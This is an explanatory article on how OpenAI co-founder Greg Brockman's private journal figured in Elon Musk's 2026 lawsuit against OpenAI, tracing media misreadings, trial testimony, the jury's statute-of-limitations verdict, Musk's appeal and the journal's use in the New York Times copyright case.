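Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told Bloomberg Government that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had made "knowingly false assurances" for "personal self-enrichment." His statement goes well beyond the ruling. The judge wrote that the notes "could be read" to suggest deceit, and her legal analysis of the fraud claim doesn't discuss Brockman's finances. When she wrote of "considerable evidence," she was referring to what Microsoft knew. OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment.

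Specialist commentators were more careful than Toberoff, though they mostly thought the entries hurt OpenAI. Chat GPT Is Eating the World wrote that Brockman's musings were open to several readings, "some perhaps innocuous," and one that would support fraud, which is very close to what the judge held. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, thought the journal and the deposition were likely to be "a major problem" for the defendants, and singled out the "morally bankrupt" passage. That passage is an odd choice as evidence of deceit, since Brockman was condemning the conversion, but a jury would probably remember it. OpenAI's side-by-side layout persuaded at least one reader, the blogger Reece (2026), who called the response "well done."

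Some of the general coverage misreported the journal. Brockman wrote of the b-corp that "it's not super clear how we get there," but Tom's Hardware printed "it's super clear how we get there." The error reverses the meaning and suggests he had the settled plan that Musk's lawyers were alleging. The site's headline also described him as plotting with Altman to oust Musk, although in the extract OpenAI had published, Altman says he would prefer to keep Musk involved.

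A less obvious error in the same article changes the order of events. The judge wrote that Brockman reached his conclusion about the b-corp "after the meeting," meaning his talk with Sutskever. Tom's Hardware inserted a note in brackets identifying it as a meeting with Musk to reaffirm the commitment to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote the "lie" passage before meeting Musk, while working out what he could honestly say, but the note makes it look as if he assured Musk of his commitment and then wrote that saying so would be a lie. In an article on April 27, the date set for the trial to begin, Fortune also put the passage after the meeting with Musk.

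## The 2026 trial, the verdict and what came after

### The claims that reached the jury

Musk dropped his fraud claim just before the trial, so the jury never considered the one part of the case for which the judge had relied on Brockman's journal. MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) covered the filings on April 21, in which he agreed to give up both fraud and constructive fraud. He also said he would not seek an award "for himself, xAI, or any fund that he controls." Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the two claims on April 24, three days before jury selection. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported that two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint remained: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). Microsoft faced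 a related claim of aiding the breach.

Musk told the court that he was dropping the fraud claim to "streamline the case" and concentrate on holding OpenAI to its charitable mission. He also had little left to gain from the claim. As Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) explained, he had stopped asking for compensation for his own losses, and the judge had ruled that without that request he could not get punitive damages. Dropping the claim also meant he didn't have to prove what the founders knew and intended. The judge had already found enough evidence to put the claim before a jury, so his decision to drop it doesn't show that the journal was weak evidence.

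But the journal was less central to the remaining claims. In a fraud trial, the jury would have had to decide what Brockman intended when he gave Musk assurances. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, for the trust claim, jurors had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk around OpenAI's formation had created a charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman later violated it. A person can violate a trust without lying to anyone. The disputed entries are also poor evidence of the terms on which Musk first gave money, because Brockman wrote them two years after the founding.

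Brockman's line that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk did bear on the trust claim, and Musk's side made "stole a charity" its theme at trial. The line suggests that Brockman thought Musk had some moral claim on the organization. It falls well short of showing that OpenAI held Musk's money in trust, and a charitable trust exists for the public's benefit, not the donor's.

On the eve of the trial, TechCentral wrote that the fight "may come down to a few pages in one executive's personal diary." That description would have been fair if this had been a fraud trial, but it was not.

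### Molo's questions and Brockman's answers

Musk's side called Brockman to the stand on Monday, May 4, so Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him before OpenAI's lawyers did. Before the jurors came in, the judge heard an argument about texts that Musk and Brockman had allegedly exchanged on April 25. According to Local News Matters, Brockman had suggested that both sides drop their claims, and Musk had answered that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America." OpenAI's lawyers called the reply a threat, but the judge kept it from the jury because they should have raised it while Musk was testifying.

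Molo began by asking about money, and Brockman agreed that he owned a stake in the for-profit worth close to $30 billion and had paid nothing for it. Molo then showed the jury the "$1B" passage. Brockman explained that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo pointed out that he had received thirty times that, and asked whether he had given the extra $29 billion back to the nonprofit. Brockman struggled to answer directly, then conceded that he had not. Local News Matters thought this was Molo's strongest moment, and Bloomberg Law used the exchange for its headline, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

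In his explanation, Brockman accepted the plain meaning of the passage, that he hoped to become very rich. This is consistent with his deposition, where he called getting rich a secondary motivation. The $30 billion is much weaker evidence than the passage of what he wanted in 2017. He got the equity after Musk had left the board, and he couldn't have known in 2017 what it would be worth nine years later. The figure mattered to the unjust enrichment claim, which was about what he had gained and whether he should keep it.

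Molo next accused Brockman of moving the nonprofit's assets into a "money-making machine" despite his fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to put the nonprofit's interests first. He also went through OpenAI's deals with other companies in which Brockman had a financial interest. *Closing Arguments in High-Stakes OpenAI Trial Focus on Reputation, Character* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Brockman called the accusation about the assets a "deep mischaracterization." He said that his entries about profits, and about how "morally bankrupt" it would be to take the nonprofit from Musk, expressed frustration.

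Frustration plausibly explains the lines about getting "out from Elon," but it doesn't fit the "morally bankrupt" passage, which Brockman wrote after a meeting with Musk that he thought had gone as well as it could. A guilty conscience would explain that passage better. That answer would also have helped Brockman more, since it would mean he had considered converting without Musk and recoiled. Luciano-Adams summarizes Brockman's reply on several entries at once, so Brockman may not have meant frustration to explain every line.

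Molo used the journal to suggest that Brockman and Altman had been looking for a way out of the nonprofit while telling Musk they were committed to it. He read from the "not honest" passage. Brockman testified that he had never made a commitment to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Xu, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

The public record mostly supports that answer. In a September 2017 message, Zilis reported what Brockman would like, and in January 2018 Brockman told Musk only that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. But in the "not honest" passage, he expected Musk to accuse them of hiding what they still wanted, which they could have done without promising anything. Local News Matters records no reply from Brockman on why he wrote that such an accusation would "correctly" describe them.

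### Thinking on paper

OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Brockman after Molo. Local News Matters reported that he became more energetic as he described the months around the founding and how he had persuaded a wavering Sutskever to leave Google. He also argued that OpenAI had kept to its mission. He said the nonprofit's stake in the company was by then worth as much as $200 billion, making the nonprofit "one of the most resourced" charities in the world. The stake's value was relevant to whether the conversion had harmed the nonprofit, but it couldn't show whether Brockman had been open with Musk in 2017.

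More important, he described the journal as a set of disorganized and sometimes contradictory thoughts. The November 6 entry fits this description, since it contains competing preferences and notes of what other people said.

It is risky to treat any one line of the journal as a settled plan, because a person thinking on paper may write down an idea to see how it looks and drop it a minute later. But people also tend to be franker in notes they expect nobody else to read, and Brockman did have the thoughts he later dropped. If he wanted two incompatible things in November, he gave Musk an incomplete picture by telling him about only one.

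The argument is also weaker for lines that other evidence supports. OpenAI has admitted that the founders privately considered removing Musk from the board, so Brockman's wish to have him out wasn't just a stray thought. Brockman confirmed under oath that the money mattered to him. His account helps him most with the "not honest" passage, where he was imagining a future quarrel and nothing else in the public record explains the word "correctly." Even there, calling the notes disorganized doesn't explain why he chose a word that conceded Musk's point.

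### How reporters read the exchanges

The Verge's *OpenAI's president does 'all the things,' except answer a question* called the journal the strongest witness for Musk so far, with Brockman himself a close second. Brockman kept asking to see lines in context, and he corrected Molo when he skipped a word while reading aloud, even "a" or "the." The reporter found this pedantic, and jurors may have too. But Brockman had some reason to be careful, since Musk's brief and the January ruling had both left out important words when quoting the journal.

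Drew, covering the trial for The Information, focused on motive and described Molo repeatedly using the stake to suggest that Brockman cared more about wealth than about OpenAI's mission. Xu described the same entries as "internal reservations" about moving to a for-profit. Each description fits part of the journal, since the "$1B" passage is about wanting money and the "morally bankrupt" passage gives a reason not to convert.

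Local News Matters wrote that Molo pointed to reflections suggesting Brockman knew a for-profit subsidiary would go back on assurances to Musk and make him and Altman "liars." The published text doesn't fully support this. In the "lie" passage, Brockman mentioned no earlier assurances and wrote about "doing b-corp," which is not necessarily the same as adding a subsidiary under the nonprofit.

### The closing arguments

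By the closing arguments on May 14, the lawyers were paying more attention to other evidence than to the journal. Molo's main target was Altman, whom several witnesses, including three former board members, had accused of lying. He used Brockman to illustrate the results of the alleged breach. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he reminded jurors that Brockman had promised the nonprofit $100,000 and never given it, yet now held a stake worth $30 billion. Its long account of the day doesn't mention either side quoting the journal, and neither does Luciano-Adams's. Molo may still have shown jurors an entry, but his argument about Brockman rested mainly on what Brockman had gained.

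To show that a trust existed, Molo relied on OpenAI's state charter and the mission statement on its website. He argued that Musk had given $38 million specifically for safe AI that would benefit humanity and not enrich any individual. Eddy answered that Musk had never attached such conditions. "The specific purposes cannot just be in his head," she told the jury. The dispute was now about what Musk had intended and whether he had told anyone, whereas the fraud dispute in the January ruling had depended on what Brockman privately intended.

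Eddy also answered the claim that the founders had schemed to take the charity. She argued that in August and September 2017 they rejected Musk's terms to stop him from gaining "absolute control" over AGI. Sutskever gave the same reason in his email of September 20. Altman had also testified that Musk first demanded 90 percent of the for-profit and later still insisted on a majority, according to *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (Taha, 2026). This gives the founders a respectable reason for refusing Musk, but it doesn't explain why Brockman expected in November that Musk would be right to say they hadn't been honest with him.

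In *Closing time*, Lopatto (2026) thought Molo had done badly. He stumbled over his words and once called Brockman "Greg Altman." In a passage that the blogger Gruber (2026) reprinted, Lopatto wrote that Molo had made it clear the jury had heard from many liars but "offered little evidence for Musk's actual legal claims." This is compatible with The Verge's earlier praise for the journal as evidence, because the entries could make Brockman look greedy or evasive without showing that Musk's donations came with enforceable conditions.

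The lawyers also argued about the statute of limitations, the three-year deadline for suing. Molo told jurors that Musk had accepted OpenAI's deals with Microsoft in 2019 and 2021 because they capped Microsoft's returns. He said Musk learned the terms of a third, much larger deal only in late 2022, and Musk saw that deal as stealing the charity. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, replied that in September 2020, more than a year before the November 14, 2021 cutoff for the claim against Microsoft, Musk had tweeted that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI.

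### The verdict

The jury of six women and three men was advisory, so the judge would decide for herself whether Musk had proved his claims. He wanted court orders, including ones to return money to the nonprofit and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. Jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. Only if he had would they consider whether a charitable trust existed and whether anyone had breached it, according to CP24's *Musk, OpenAI lawyers begin closing arguments in landmark trial* (2026).

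The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 on the morning of May 18. At 10:23, while the judge was holding a hearing on possible remedies, a court officer handed her a note saying they had finished. They had unanimously found that Musk sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge adopted the finding at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

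The journal couldn't have helped Musk much with the deadline, because the jury had to decide what Musk knew and the journal was evidence of what Brockman thought. Musk didn't see it until the lawsuit. The November 6 entry may even favor OpenAI on this point. In it, Musk hears that the laboratory might need $10 billion and predicts that the figure would scare donors away, so he had reason early on to expect OpenAI to look for investors.

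Jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). So they made no finding on whether there was a trust, whether Brockman had enriched himself unjustly, or what the journal proved. The form doesn't support The Decoder's guess, in its original report, that the jury was persuaded by OpenAI's argument that Musk himself had proposed a for-profit.

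Both sides overstated what the jury had decided. It had not ruled on Musk's motives or on whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor." Musk wrote on X that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves in this way and that the only question was when.

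The three years start when the person suing knows or should know of the wrong, so successful concealment would normally give a plaintiff more time. Musk misdescribed this rule in another post, which Taha quotes, when he complained that the judge had made it safe to rob a charity as long as the thief could keep it secret for a few years. The jury's finding means that, whatever OpenAI did, Musk had enough information to act on it earlier.

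### The appeal

Outside the courthouse, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff gave a one-word response, "appeal." Musk then said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He complained that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, and said he was appealing because a precedent for looting charities would be "incredibly destructive," according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, since the date by which Musk should have known about the alleged wrongdoing is a question of fact. Appeals courts usually defer to trial courts on such questions and look mainly for legal errors.

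A successful appeal could revive the trust and enrichment claims. It probably wouldn't produce a ruling on whether Brockman lied to Musk in 2017, because that question was the core of the fraud claim, which Musk had asked the judge to dismiss.

### The journal in the copyright case

In a separate case in New York, The New York Times, other newspapers and a group of authors are suing OpenAI for copying their work to train its models. They learned that the journal existed when the California court unsealed documents from Musk's case, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times, Authors Seek OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On January 30, 2026, they asked for portions of it, arguing that it contained information relevant to whether the training was fair use, the rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

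Magistrate Judge Ona Wang granted the request on March 9. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she also ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs of its models' output and postponed deciding whether to penalize the company. Courts weighing fair use consider whether the copying had a commercial purpose, so Brockman's notes about making money could matter in this case too, though what he told Musk is much less likely to be relevant.

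The order gave the plaintiffs' lawyers access to parts of the journal but did not make them public. On May 21, three days after the verdict in Oakland, MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026) reported that Wang had also ordered OpenAI to turn over deposition transcripts from Musk's case. The transcripts included those of Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and Brockman, whom Musk's lawyers had questioned about the journal.
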